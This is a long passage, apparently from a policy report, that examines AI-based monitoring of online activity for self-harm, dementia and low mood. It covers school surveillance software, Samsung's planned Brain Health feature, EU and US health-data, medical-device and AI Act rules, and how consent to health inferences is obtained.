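American schools have acted on similar alerts for years. Their software scans what students write and search for on school accounts and devices. If any text suggests self-harm or violence, the software sends it to staff with the student's name. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) explains that schools adopted the software because youth suicide was rising and they had too few psychologists and counsellors.

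Schools' monitoring of students' online activity often continues after the school day ends. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this monitoring. Twelve stated that they monitored students around the clock, including outside school. Ten used artificial intelligence to flag activity, but only six had people review the flags. Two offered a crisis response in which their own staff could decide to contact the police. Students whose only computer belongs to the school are monitored most heavily, since they also use it for their private lives.

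#### Whether the software saves lives

Some counsellors are convinced the alerts help. In Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024), an elementary school counsellor recalls a child who searched "how to die" but was in no danger. She still values the software because other alerts let her intervene.

The companies make much larger claims. Gaggle, one of the best-known vendors, said it had saved 1,408 lives in one year. According to Education Week (2021), it based this number on reports from school districts and on flagged content containing a clear suicide plan. But many people who write down a plan never act on it, and a friend or parent may already have been helping, so Gaggle can't count every such alert as a life saved. By 2023, it claimed to have saved 5,790 lives over five years, according to the digital rights group EFF.

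*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* offers stronger evidence. It compares youth suicide rates in 65 US counties where schools kept using Beacon, a monitoring product, with rates in 1,236 other counties. The rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average in the Beacon counties was 26.4% lower. The difference remained after adjustment for population and region. According to the paper, the study supports only limited conclusions about cause. GoGuardian (2025), which sells Beacon, writes "We analyzed" when describing the research, so the company seems to have carried out at least part of it.

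The effect is also surprisingly large. Beacon can directly help only students whose schools use it. If it covered half of the young people in those counties, it would have had to cut suicides among that half by 53% to produce an overall fall of 26.4%. Districts that kept paying for Beacon may also have hired more counsellors or recovered faster from the pandemic, which could explain the fall instead. Comparing counties can't separate these explanations. School districts could separate them by introducing the software in a random order and comparing hospital admissions for self-harm.

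A local success story has similar problems. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that Neosho, a Missouri district, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and had none in the next four years. Districts often buy such software after an unusually bad period, so the earlier average may overstate the long-term rate. If the long-term rate were two a year, the chance of four years without a suicide would be about 1 in 3,000. If it were one every two years, the chance would be about 14%, and a company with many customers could find several districts like this to advertise.

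#### How many alerts are mistaken

The best public figures on mistaken alerts come from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. Over 200 came from homework. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

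That leaves about 400 alerts that officials did not dismiss, although not all of them involved a student in danger. Officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, some alerts were very valuable, but well over half still exposed a student's writing for no good reason. We also can't tell from these figures how many students in danger the software missed.

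False alerts can affect a large share of students. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, were the subject of an alert within a year, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At an arts school, where students may be more likely to write dark fiction, the share was about one in four. One counsellor welcomed even the false alarms as a chance to meet students she didn't know, but a student called in over a short story may reasonably not welcome the meeting.

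Answering alerts also takes time away from other students. According to Reason (2024), a counselling director in Missouri said the work took up about a quarter of his time and a third of other counsellors' time. He also found the system hard to switch off, even in the summer holidays, because a student might die. A school that fears blame for one missed case has a reason to keep monitoring even if it has no evidence that monitoring helps.

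#### Outing, police and hospital

Software that monitors students for self-harm can also reveal their sexuality or gender. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) notes that some products have treated words such as "gay" and "queer" as risk factors. Records from Vancouver show that at least six students were potentially outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender, according to Newsday. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to their family. Even if the student was at risk, the alert took away their choice of whether and when to tell their family.

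Some alerts lead to compulsory treatment. Lurye reports that the school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these students may have been in immediate danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic. We would need to know how the students fared afterwards to judge how many were helped and how many were harmed.

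In Tennessee, officers arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle, her school's monitoring software, flagged an offensive joke in a chat with friends. Her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". A vendor can design an alert for a counsellor, but it can't control how the school responds or what the law requires.

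Students have little power to end the monitoring. In August 2025, current and former students in Lawrence sued their district, alleging that it searched everyone's work without suspicion. The district asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using the monitoring software Gaggle. But it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which monitors the same kinds of files, emails and accounts, according to Smith in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

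### Samsung's planned warnings to families

Samsung's Brain Health feature would add family alerts to an ordinary consumer product. In 2025, Samsung claimed its research on typing and walking was "comparable to hospital-based dementia screening tests", though Android Authority reported that the company was still improving and validating the technology. Samsung's original plans also covered message patterns and app use, but a later report on the product mentioned only voice, gait and sleep, according to Android Authority's *Samsung 'Brain Health' could launch soon to detect early signs of dementia* (2025).

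Besides alerting families, the feature would offer the user personalised brain training, according to Elektronik Medical's *Brain Health* (2026). Samsung says it would process most of the data on the device. This would make the data harder for thieves or advertisers to obtain, but it would not protect the user from a relative's mistaken reaction to the warning, which Samsung intends the relative to receive.

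Samsung does not appear to have released Brain Health by late 2026. The watches that Samsung (2026) announced in July have new features for heart health, fitness, hearing and vital signs, but none for cognition. An October update to its health app focused on sleep and running (황, 2026, *삼성전자, '삼성 헬스' 업데이트⋯수면·러닝 맞춤형 코칭 강화*). Samsung's one-year study with the University of California, San Francisco, only began recruiting in early 2026, so Samsung can't have complete results before 2027.

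황 (2026), in *부모님 약 드셨나, 활동량 줄었나”⋯삼성 헬스, '커넥티드 케어' 강화*, reports that Samsung's health app already lets adult children see, with a parent's consent, how much the parent walks and sleeps and whether they have taken their medication. A daughter who notices that her mother has hardly moved all day can phone her. If Samsung added a dementia warning to this service, it would tell the daughter something much more serious than the step counts her mother had agreed to share.

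### The argument that monitoring protects autonomy

Undetected illness can take away far more control than a warning does. If a man's dementia goes undiagnosed until a crisis, his children may have to make every decision at once, whereas an earlier warning could have let him plan ahead himself. Severe depression can also distort people's choices, and someone who recovers may be grateful that a friend intervened against their wishes.

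For some older people, the alternative to monitoring is a care home. Felber and colleagues found that many were willing to give up some privacy for safety and the chance to stay in their own homes, and that they often worried less about privacy than about cost and ease of use. Someone who would rather share a log of their online activity than leave their home is exercising control over their own life, and a designer who withheld that option to protect their privacy would be overriding their decision.

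It is less certain whether early warnings give people more control in practice. If they did, people who received them should make more plans, but the Indiana screening trial found no increase in advance care planning. A warning is more likely to be useful if someone then helps the person make those plans.

Some people have good reasons to ask others to watch for signs of illness. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that she spends recklessly when she becomes manic and that she never recognises the early signs. While she is well, she could ask her sister to receive an alert if the woman's phone use changes sharply, and they could agree on what the sister may do. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. It limits what the woman can do later, but for a purpose she chose.

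Her arrangement uses much the same technology as the other cases but differs in who chose the monitoring, who receives the alert and whether the monitored person can stop it.

| Case | Who chose the monitoring | Who receives the alert | Can the person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | A follower | That follower | Not at first; later by contacting the charity |
| School software | The school | Staff, sometimes police | Usually only by avoiding school accounts and devices |
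| Brain Health, as announced | Presumably the user | The user and relatives | Samsung has not given details |
| The woman with bipolar disorder | The woman herself | A sister she named | On terms she agreed while well |

The claim that monitoring protects autonomy is strongest for the woman with bipolar disorder and weakest for Samaritans Radar, which let strangers monitor someone without that person's consent. Schools have a better case than those strangers because they are responsible for children who may be in danger. But that responsibility justifies monitoring only if the monitoring helps students, and the evidence that it does is still weak.

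A person's choice may also be less free than it looks. Felber and colleagues report that older people may accept technology to avoid burdening others. A father might agree to monitoring because his children say they will otherwise worry, or that he will have to move. Being able to turn it off may not help him much if his daughter gets a message when he does and phones to ask what he is hiding. He can stop the monitoring freely only if she would treat his decision as ordinary. A designer can make this easier by letting him pause the alerts without notifying her, but she might then assume he is well because she has received no alerts.

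## Finding out which laws apply

People whose online activity is monitored may have legal rights, which depend on where they live, who runs the software and how its maker describes it. A reviewer needs to ask whether the law treats the inferred health state as health data, whether the system is legally a medical device, whether the European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools applies, and whether the person has a right to see the prediction.

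### Health data in the European Union

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. As O'Donoghue, Lawrence and Wilde-Detmering explain in *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data*, Article 9 prohibits the processing of certain categories of sensitive data, including data concerning health, unless an exemption applies. The GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. A diagnosis clearly qualifies, but a list of paused videos doesn't look like health data, so whether it is covered depends largely on how the courts treat health information inferred from other data.

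The Court of Justice of the European Union has read Article 9 broadly in three cases. C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required an official's declaration of interests, including his partner's name, to appear online. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from the name. The Court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

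C-252/21, decided in July 2023, is the case closest to passive monitoring. It concerned Facebook's practice of combining its users' data with records of their visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that such records can fall under Article 9 if they reveal sensitive information, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it. An incorrect inference that someone has dementia can therefore have the same protection as a correct one.

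C-21/23, decided in October 2024, concerned a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. According to Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, the Court considered it enough that someone could infer the customer's health "by means of a mental combination or deduction". It made no difference that the customer might have been buying for somebody else, according to datenrecht.ch. Because the Court accepted a degree of probability, a company can't escape Article 9 by pointing out that its score is only an estimate. The same judgment lets member states allow competitors to sue over GDPR violations, so a rival app maker could take a company to court even if no user complained.

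After these rulings, a company that calculates a memory score for an identifiable person would struggle to argue that the score is not health data. It is less clear whether the activity log behind the score is health data too. Anyone can guess why a customer orders hay fever tablets, but it takes a trained model to find signs of cognitive decline in a list of pauses. If every log in which a model could find such signs were health data, almost all online activity would be, and the Court has not decided where the category ends. The safest reading is that a log becomes health data as soon as a company collects it to score someone's health. A platform that keeps the same log only so that users can resume videos has a better case for treating it as ordinary personal data. It could then accumulate years of logs under the GDPR's general rules, and Article 9 would apply only when it decided to analyse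 them for signs of illness.

For a consumer product, the usual exemption is explicit consent. PYMNTS's *CJEU Competitors Can Sue Over GDPR Breaches, Health Data Defined* reports that the law firm White & Case thinks the pharmacy ruling will probably lead companies to ask for it. Other exemptions cover medical care and some research. A company's "legitimate interest", which justifies much ordinary data processing, is not enough for health data. National data protection authorities can order a company to stop and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

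### Pending changes to EU data protection law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one proposal, information might no longer count as personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person. A company that stored activity logs under random numbers could then have argued that the GDPR, including Article 9, did not apply to it.

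The EU's data protection authorities objected that the definition should state what personal data is "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal*. The member states' draft compromise appears to have dropped the change, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March. Poland welcomed the deletion but remained open to another way of dealing with the issue, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

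The Commission also proposed new exemptions from Article 9. One would allow biometric authentication under the user's sole control, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Another would cover sensitive data that appears incidentally in AI training, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explained in June, while negotiations continued. This second exemption might help a company that trained a general model on search logs that happened to mention illnesses, but it would be little help to a product designed to detect decline, because obtaining health information is that product's whole purpose.

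None of these proposals would narrow the definition of health data, so the three rulings remain the best guide. A reviewer should still check the final text before approving a product, particularly if its developer relies on random identifiers.

### Health data in the United States

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly covers healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them, although many Americans assume it protects all their health information. The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) notes in its opening findings that health data collected by certain apps and websites does not have the same protection. HIPAA therefore doesn't usually apply to a video platform or the developer of a browser extension. It usually would apply if a memory clinic gave the extension to its patients and hired the developer to process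 the results, even though the log and the score would be the same.

Washington's act fills much of this gap. It covers information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health, including "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data" that a company extracts from other information with an algorithm. Inferring health data counts as collecting it. A company needs opt-in consent for a specified purpose, unless the collection is necessary to provide something the consumer asked for. That exception would cover a memory score produced by an app installed to monitor memory, but not one produced by a study aid.

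*Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2025) gives the example of a retailer that calculated a "pregnancy prediction score" from shoppers' purchases. The act protects that score, but not records of toiletry purchases that a company never uses to identify anyone's health status. By the same reasoning, a list of watched videos would usually fall outside the act until someone used it to infer the viewer's health. Typing rhythm may be different, because the act counts keystroke patterns that contain identifying information as biometric data, which it treats as health data. Logging those patterns could require consent even before anyone infers anything from them.

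The act has no exemption for small developers. A company with five users still has to comply if it does business in Washington or aims its product at consumers there. But the act does not protect people acting as employees. It also exempts government agencies, the contractors that process data for them, and records covered by the federal law on student privacy, so it would not apply to much of the school monitoring described earlier. Research that an ethics board oversees is exempt too.

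Washington's attorney general and private individuals can both enforce the act through the state's consumer protection law. A person who sues under that law must show injury to their business or property, so distress over a false alarm would probably not be enough.

Elsewhere in the country, protection depends largely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not the data legally counts as health data, and it used this power to obtain the order that banned BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising. Its Health Breach Notification Rule can also require health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when they have disclosed data without permission. But a company that openly says it scores its users' memory is not deceiving them. The FTC would then have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it causes substantial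 harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The agency usually acts after the harm has happened, and individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

### Whether the system is a medical device

Software can be a medical device even if it comes without hardware. This classification is the main way a regulator could require evidence that a score works before people rely on it. In the United States, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to those purposes.

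*General Wellness* (2026), published in January, explains the current position of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices. Its list of wellness purposes includes "mental acuity", so a developer can promise to improve concentration or problem-solving. A product falls outside the policy if its advertising, user interface or functionality refers to a specific disease or a diagnostic threshold, or if its maker claims clinical accuracy or intends it for screening.

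A wellness product may tell users that seeing a health professional could help. The message must not name a disease, call the result abnormal or recommend treatment, and the product must not provide ongoing alerts for managing a disease. Small changes in wording can therefore affect how the FDA treats the software.

| What the developer writes | Probable treatment under the FDA's policy |
|---|---|
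| "Keep track of your mental sharpness" | Wellness |
| "Your answers were slower this month. A check-up may be helpful." | Wellness |
| "Your answers are abnormally slow" | Outside the wellness policy |
| "As accurate as a clinic's memory test" | Outside the wellness policy |
| "Screens for early signs of dementia" | Medical device |

This creates a problem for neutral wording, one of Cogniscope's three safeguards. Such wording may spare users unnecessary fear, but it also helps the developer avoid having to prove to the FDA that the software is accurate. Wording alone does not decide whether the developer needs that proof, because the FDA can also consider how a product works and how its maker sells it. An extension's built-in threshold for MCI is arguably diagnostic, even if its messages are neutral. But the FDA does not plan to examine such products, so it may never find the threshold.

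Samsung's planned Brain Health feature would be harder to present as a wellness product, because the company has compared the research behind it with hospital screening tests for dementia. Samsung says the feature will not diagnose anyone, but that would not be enough to qualify it as wellness, because the FDA's wellness policy excludes screening and claims of clinical equivalence as well as diagnosis.

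The FDA's policy is not binding, and the agency states that wellness status does not show that a product is safe or effective. The policy also does not limit who receives an alert. For example, the FDA lists software that tracks what people eat and warns a family member about unhealthy habits as software that is not a device. If the developer sends scores to doctors instead, the FDA's separate guidance on software for clinicians becomes relevant. Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the less a doctor can understand about how the software works, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device.

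The EU also relies on the maker's stated purpose, which regulators judge from labels, instructions, advertising and the maker's clinical evaluation. The Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or prognosis of disease, but not software for lifestyle and wellbeing. A product sold as a way to predict dementia is therefore a medical device even if it never diagnoses anyone. Software that informs diagnostic decisions usually needs a certificate from an independent body before it goes on sale. If the dementia product were instead sold with a promise of "mental sharpness", it might not need a certificate in the EU either.

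### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as data from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

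The guidelines treat how a person types as biometric data, but not what they type. They do not mention lists of watched videos, which record a person's choices rather than their body movements. Other parts of an activity log are harder to classify.

| Data used to infer an employee's or student's emotions | Is it biometric? |
|---|---|
| Typing rhythm | Yes, according to the guidelines |
| The words someone types | No, according to the guidelines |
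| A list of watched videos | Almost certainly not |
| Mouse movements | Probably, because they record how a hand moves |
| Pauses and rewinds | Unclear |

An employer in the EU is therefore not allowed to infer sadness from how fast someone types, but the ban would not stop the employer from inferring it from the person's searches, which may reveal far more. Software like Gaggle, which reads what students write, would also mostly fall outside the ban. The GDPR would still apply to all of this monitoring.

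A memory score is probably outside the ban whatever data it uses, because cognitive decline is not an emotion and the guidelines state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. Low mood is harder to classify. The guidelines also state that a system for detecting depression or burnout at work or in education would remain prohibited, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement because depression is an illness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers mood at all, since neither the law nor the guidelines distinguish mood from emotion. A cautious reviewer should assume that an employer or school may not use typing rhythm to detect low mood. The medical exception is narrow, and the Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices.

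The definition of biometric data is also open to challenge. Under the GDPR, data is biometric only if it allows someone to identify a particular person, but the Commission does not apply that condition to the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the AI Act's recitals call for the term to be interpreted in light of the GDPR. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice has the final word. If the courts adopted the narrower definition, typing software that could not identify anyone might fall outside the ban.

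Emotion recognition from biometric data is legal in most other settings, but the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Developers will have to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight, and whoever uses the system must tell the people it analyses that it is in use. The Commission's guidelines give the example of choosing adverts based on emotions inferred from customers' typing. The workplace ban does not cover this, but separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people might.

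The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amended *Article 113* of the Act gives the new dates. The regulation did not delay the existing bans. These have applied since February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

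| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Enforcement of the ban by national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for stand-alone emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

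Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties kept their original date. A consumer app that infers sadness from typing therefore has to tell people what it is doing, but does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

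### Whether the person may see the prediction

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, so an assessment of someone can be their personal data even if they did not supply it. A memory score about an identifiable person should therefore be included. The company normally has a month to respond and can't charge for the first copy. It must also explain why it uses the data and how long it plans to keep it. Since a 2023 ruling, it has usually had to name the recipients of the data if the person asks. A company could not lawfully use Cogniscope's safeguard that only authorised reviewers can see a prediction to refuse an ordinary request from the person it describes.

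People can also ask how some automated decisions were made. C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

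With this kind of explanation, the viewer in the earlier Cogniscope example could learn that the software would not have flagged him if he had answered in 6 seconds instead of 12. He would learn much more from this than from the formula, and he might remember that he had been cooking at the time.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. More seriously, this right to an explanation covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. A message suggesting a check-up may not qualify, but an insurer's refusal based heavily on a memory score probably would. The Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Human review, another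 of Cogniscope's safeguards, could weaken the right because a company might argue that its reviewer made the decision, though the person could still demand the score.

Washington's act also gives consumers access to their health data, including inferences. A company has 45 days to respond, which it can extend once by another 45, and must provide the information free up to twice a year. It must also list every third party with which it has shared or sold the data and provide a way to contact them. The act does not require the company to explain how the software reached its result. HIPAA gives patients access to most of their medical records, but not to a score held by a video platform. In any of these places, people can ask only if they know that the company exists and may have scored them.

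### One extension in three places

Suppose a company sells a browser extension to adults for private use. The extension records pauses in videos and typing rhythm in search boxes, and sends both to the company, which calculates a memory score and a low-mood score for each user every month. The company advertises the extension as a way to "keep track of your mental sharpness" and never names a disease in its messages. The third location is a US state with neither a law like Washington's nor a general privacy law.

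| Question | Germany | Washington State | The other US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the scores legally health data? | Yes, so the company will probably need explicit consent | Yes, so it needs consent unless the scoring is necessary for what the user requested | HIPAA does not apply, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices |
| Is the extension a medical device? | Probably not with this wording, though its function could raise doubts | Probably not, under the FDA's wellness policy | The same as in Washington |
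| Does the emotion ban apply? | Not to private use, but the company should tell users about the mood score | No | No |
| May users see their scores? | Yes, normally within a month | Yes, normally within 45 days | Only if the company chooses or has promised to show them |

If an employer in Munich installed the extension on staff computers, the AI Act would probably ban the low-mood score because it uses typing rhythm. The ban would not cover the memory score, but the employer would still need an exemption under Article 9 of the GDPR. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that the AI Act's bans require a case-by-case assessment. An employer in Seattle could install the extension on staff computers without breaking Washington's health data act, because the act does not count employees as consumers.

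The answers would also change if the company began advertising the extension as a test for early dementia. It would then have to meet the rules for medical devices in all three places. If a clinic in the third state gave the extension to its patients and hired the company to run it, HIPAA would usually apply, and patients would have a right to ask the clinic for any scores it kept in their records. Someone in that state who bought the extension from the web store would not have that right.

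## Asking for consent and keeping it valid

Where the law requires consent to a memory score, companies usually collect it with a click. A click doesn't show that the person knew software would look for signs of dementia in their online activity. People whose memory is declining may also forget that they consented, or lose the ability to reconsider.

### Agreeing to an inference

Consent to data collection is different from consent to inference. Many people would let a company record their pauses in a video, for example, but refuse to let it use that record to draw conclusions about their health. Erickson and Largent argue in *Monitoring (on) Your Mind* that paying bills online or using a smart oven does not imply consent to having one's brain health measured, because few people know that these activities can reveal it. Participants in the Priva-See study became less willing to share data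 once they saw what a model could infer from it.

Farooque and colleagues state that users of the Cogniscope extension learn about data collection when they start and that participation is voluntary. They do not mention telling users what the software may infer from the data. None of the 18 tables in Cogniscope's database is specifically for consent, so a reviewer would have no obvious place to check what a user had agreed to.

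To consent to an inference, a person needs to know five things.

| What the person needs to know | Example of a clear answer |
|---|---|
| Which states the software infers | "We estimate whether your memory may be getting worse. We do not estimate your mood." |
| How reliable the result is | "Of every 100 people we flag, about 38 have dementia and 62 do not. We miss one in five people who have it." |
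| How long the monitoring lasts | "We record for 12 months, then stop unless you renew." |
| Who sees the result | "You and our nurse." |
| What they may do with it | "The nurse may phone to offer you a memory test. She may not contact your family." |

The reliability figures come from the earlier example with 7% prevalence. Cogniscope's developers could not supply such figures because they have tested the score only on simulated users. To be honest, they would have to write "We do not know how often this is wrong", which belongs on the consent form for a research study.

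People may find it hardest to guess how others could use a result. In *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?*, Simon, Evans and colleagues (2022) warn that a device's inferences about someone's cognition, accurate or not, could influence guardianship proceedings in the United States. Under guardianship, a person can lose the right to vote, manage property or decide where to live. Users may assume that a device no doctor prescribed can't have such serious consequences.

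Even researchers struggle to explain this kind of monitoring. RADAR-AD, a European study, used watches, phone apps and other devices to monitor more than 220 people for up to eight weeks. Participants ranged from healthy volunteers to people with moderate Alzheimer's dementia. In *Ethical challenges of using remote monitoring technologies for clinical research*, their analysis of how ethics committees reviewed the study, Muurling, Pasmooij and colleagues (2023) consider it almost impossible to tell participants completely, simply and clearly what data researchers collect, how they will analyse it and who can access it.

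People don't need a complete explanation to make a good decision. They need to know how many false alarms the classifier produces, but not the details of how it works. Experts surveyed for *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* strongly agreed that explaining risks, limitations and results at a suitable reading level was both necessary and feasible. They were less confident that developers could make the algorithms explainable.

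A doctor can also adapt an explanation when a patient looks puzzled. In *Ethics in digital phenotyping*, Dino, Pressman and colleagues ask whether anyone can offer a similar assurance outside the clinic, since people with Alzheimer's disease may have trouble understanding results that matter greatly to them. A consent screen can at least check whether the person understands the main points, and offer a phone call if they don't.

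### Opt-in, opt-out and bundled terms

Opt-in monitoring starts only after the person agrees to it, while opt-out monitoring runs until they refuse. With bundled consent, a company includes the monitoring in the terms for a whole product, so anyone who refuses the monitoring must also give up the product.

Simon and colleagues illustrate bundling with an imaginary 77-year-old, Janice, whose daughter buys her a smart speaker that can detect signs of cognitive decline in speech. Janice may want it to play music and report the weather, but not to assess her memory. The company may not let her choose, and it can later change what the speaker does by updating the software and the terms. She is unlikely to read those terms. Simon and colleagues note that 22,000 people once signed up for free public Wi-Fi under terms that committed them to 1,000 hours of community service.

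| Type of consent | What the person does | If they do nothing | What their agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Chooses the monitoring separately | No monitoring | They wanted it, provided they understood it |
| Opt-out | Finds the setting and refuses | Monitoring runs | Very little, as they may not have noticed it |
| Bundled | Accepts the terms for everything | They can't use the product | They wanted the product |

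Opt-out consent is particularly unsuitable for monitoring memory. To refuse, a person has to notice the monitoring, remember to turn it off and navigate a settings menu. Someone with cognitive decline may struggle with all of these, so the people the software is meant to detect are the least able to opt out.

If a company hides opt-in monitoring in a menu, only enthusiasts will find it. The company can instead ask every user once, with "yes" and "no" equally easy to choose and neither preselected. Every user then hears about the offer, and the company monitors only those who accept.

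### How people respond when asked

SERENADE, a project in Milan, asked people with MCI to live with sensors for a year. Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues (2025) report in *The SERENADE project* that only 30% of those invited accepted. The researchers aim to recruit 30 people who live alone and were monitoring 18 when they published. The equipment includes motion, door and drawer sensors, a mat under the mattress, a watch and a wall-mounted tablet that gives weekly cognitive tests. The researchers left out cameras and microphones because they thought people would find them too intrusive.

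People who declined to have sensors in their homes doubted the sensors' value, felt that they invaded privacy, disliked how they looked or did not want guests to know about the monitoring. Many of those who took part also refused to share their location. A browser extension adds no visible device to the home, so more people might accept it, though perhaps partly because they forget it is there. It can also record what someone reads about, which a sensor on a fridge door can't.

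Surveys suggest much greater willingness. Lawrence, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Technology Use and Monitoring Preferences in Older Adults*, asked 171 people with normal cognition or mild cognitive impairment what they would let software monitor to describe their everyday functioning. Of these studies, this one comes closest to covering online activity logs, because it asked about typing and app use.

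| What the software would monitor | Share open to it |
|---|---|
| Mobility | 86% |
| Total time on the phone | 80.1% |
| Typing speed and errors | 76.6% |
| Types of app used | 69% |
| Location | 63.8% |
| Number of calls made and received | 61.9% |

None of these figures covers the words people search for or the pages they read. The respondents' average age was 56, and all were comfortable enough online to complete a survey of about half an hour. They were also answering a hypothetical question, whereas people invited to join SERENADE would have had to let technicians into their homes.

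*Older Adults' Views of Smartphone-Based Monitoring for Dementia Risk* (Hackett, Wurtz and colleagues, 2025) describes hour-long discussions about smartphone monitoring with 17 people who had normal cognition and an average age of 77. Afterwards, 76% said they would be likely to join a study. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 93%. All came from an Alzheimer's research centre, so they were probably more willing than most people to join research. Some questioned whether the data would be clinically useful, and their unease depended on the type of data.

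People who have already agreed to monitoring are happier with it than those who have not. *Feasibility and acceptability of an in-home digital device health and activity assessment* reports that all seven residents in a year-long Texas pilot were satisfied with their privacy. If 30% of those invited to a study accept and all of them are satisfied, a survey of participants would find 100% satisfaction even if everyone else declined because of privacy. Developers who cite satisfaction figures should also report how many people refused and how many left. The review *Smartphones in mental health* describes a Swiss study in which half of 126 adults with depression uninstalled a monitoring app within two weeks.

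An explanation can change how people feel about monitoring. Mis, Lester‐Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Digital data privacy concerns of cognitively normal and impaired older adults*, studied 51 people with an average age of 75, of whom 19 scored in the impaired range on a short cognitive test. All were enrolling in a study that would use digital technology to passively monitor their everyday behaviour, not just their online activity. They rated their privacy concerns before and after a brief presentation on what data the researchers would and would not collect and how to turn off parts of the collection. Concern fell after the presentation, with no clear difference between the impaired and unimpaired participants.

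However, participants did not rate their knowledge of how to protect their privacy higher afterwards. The lesson may have taught them something they did not notice learning, or it may mainly have reassured them. The study had no comparison group, so spending time with friendly researchers could have had a similar effect. A company could also mistake reassurance for understanding if it tested consent screens to find the one that worries people least. It should test whether users can say who will see their score and how often a flag is wrong.

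### Who is missing when people have to opt in

The best argument against opt-in consent is that the people who most need monitoring may never sign up. Someone who lives alone and has begun to forget appointments may ignore the invitation, while a healthy retired engineer accepts it.

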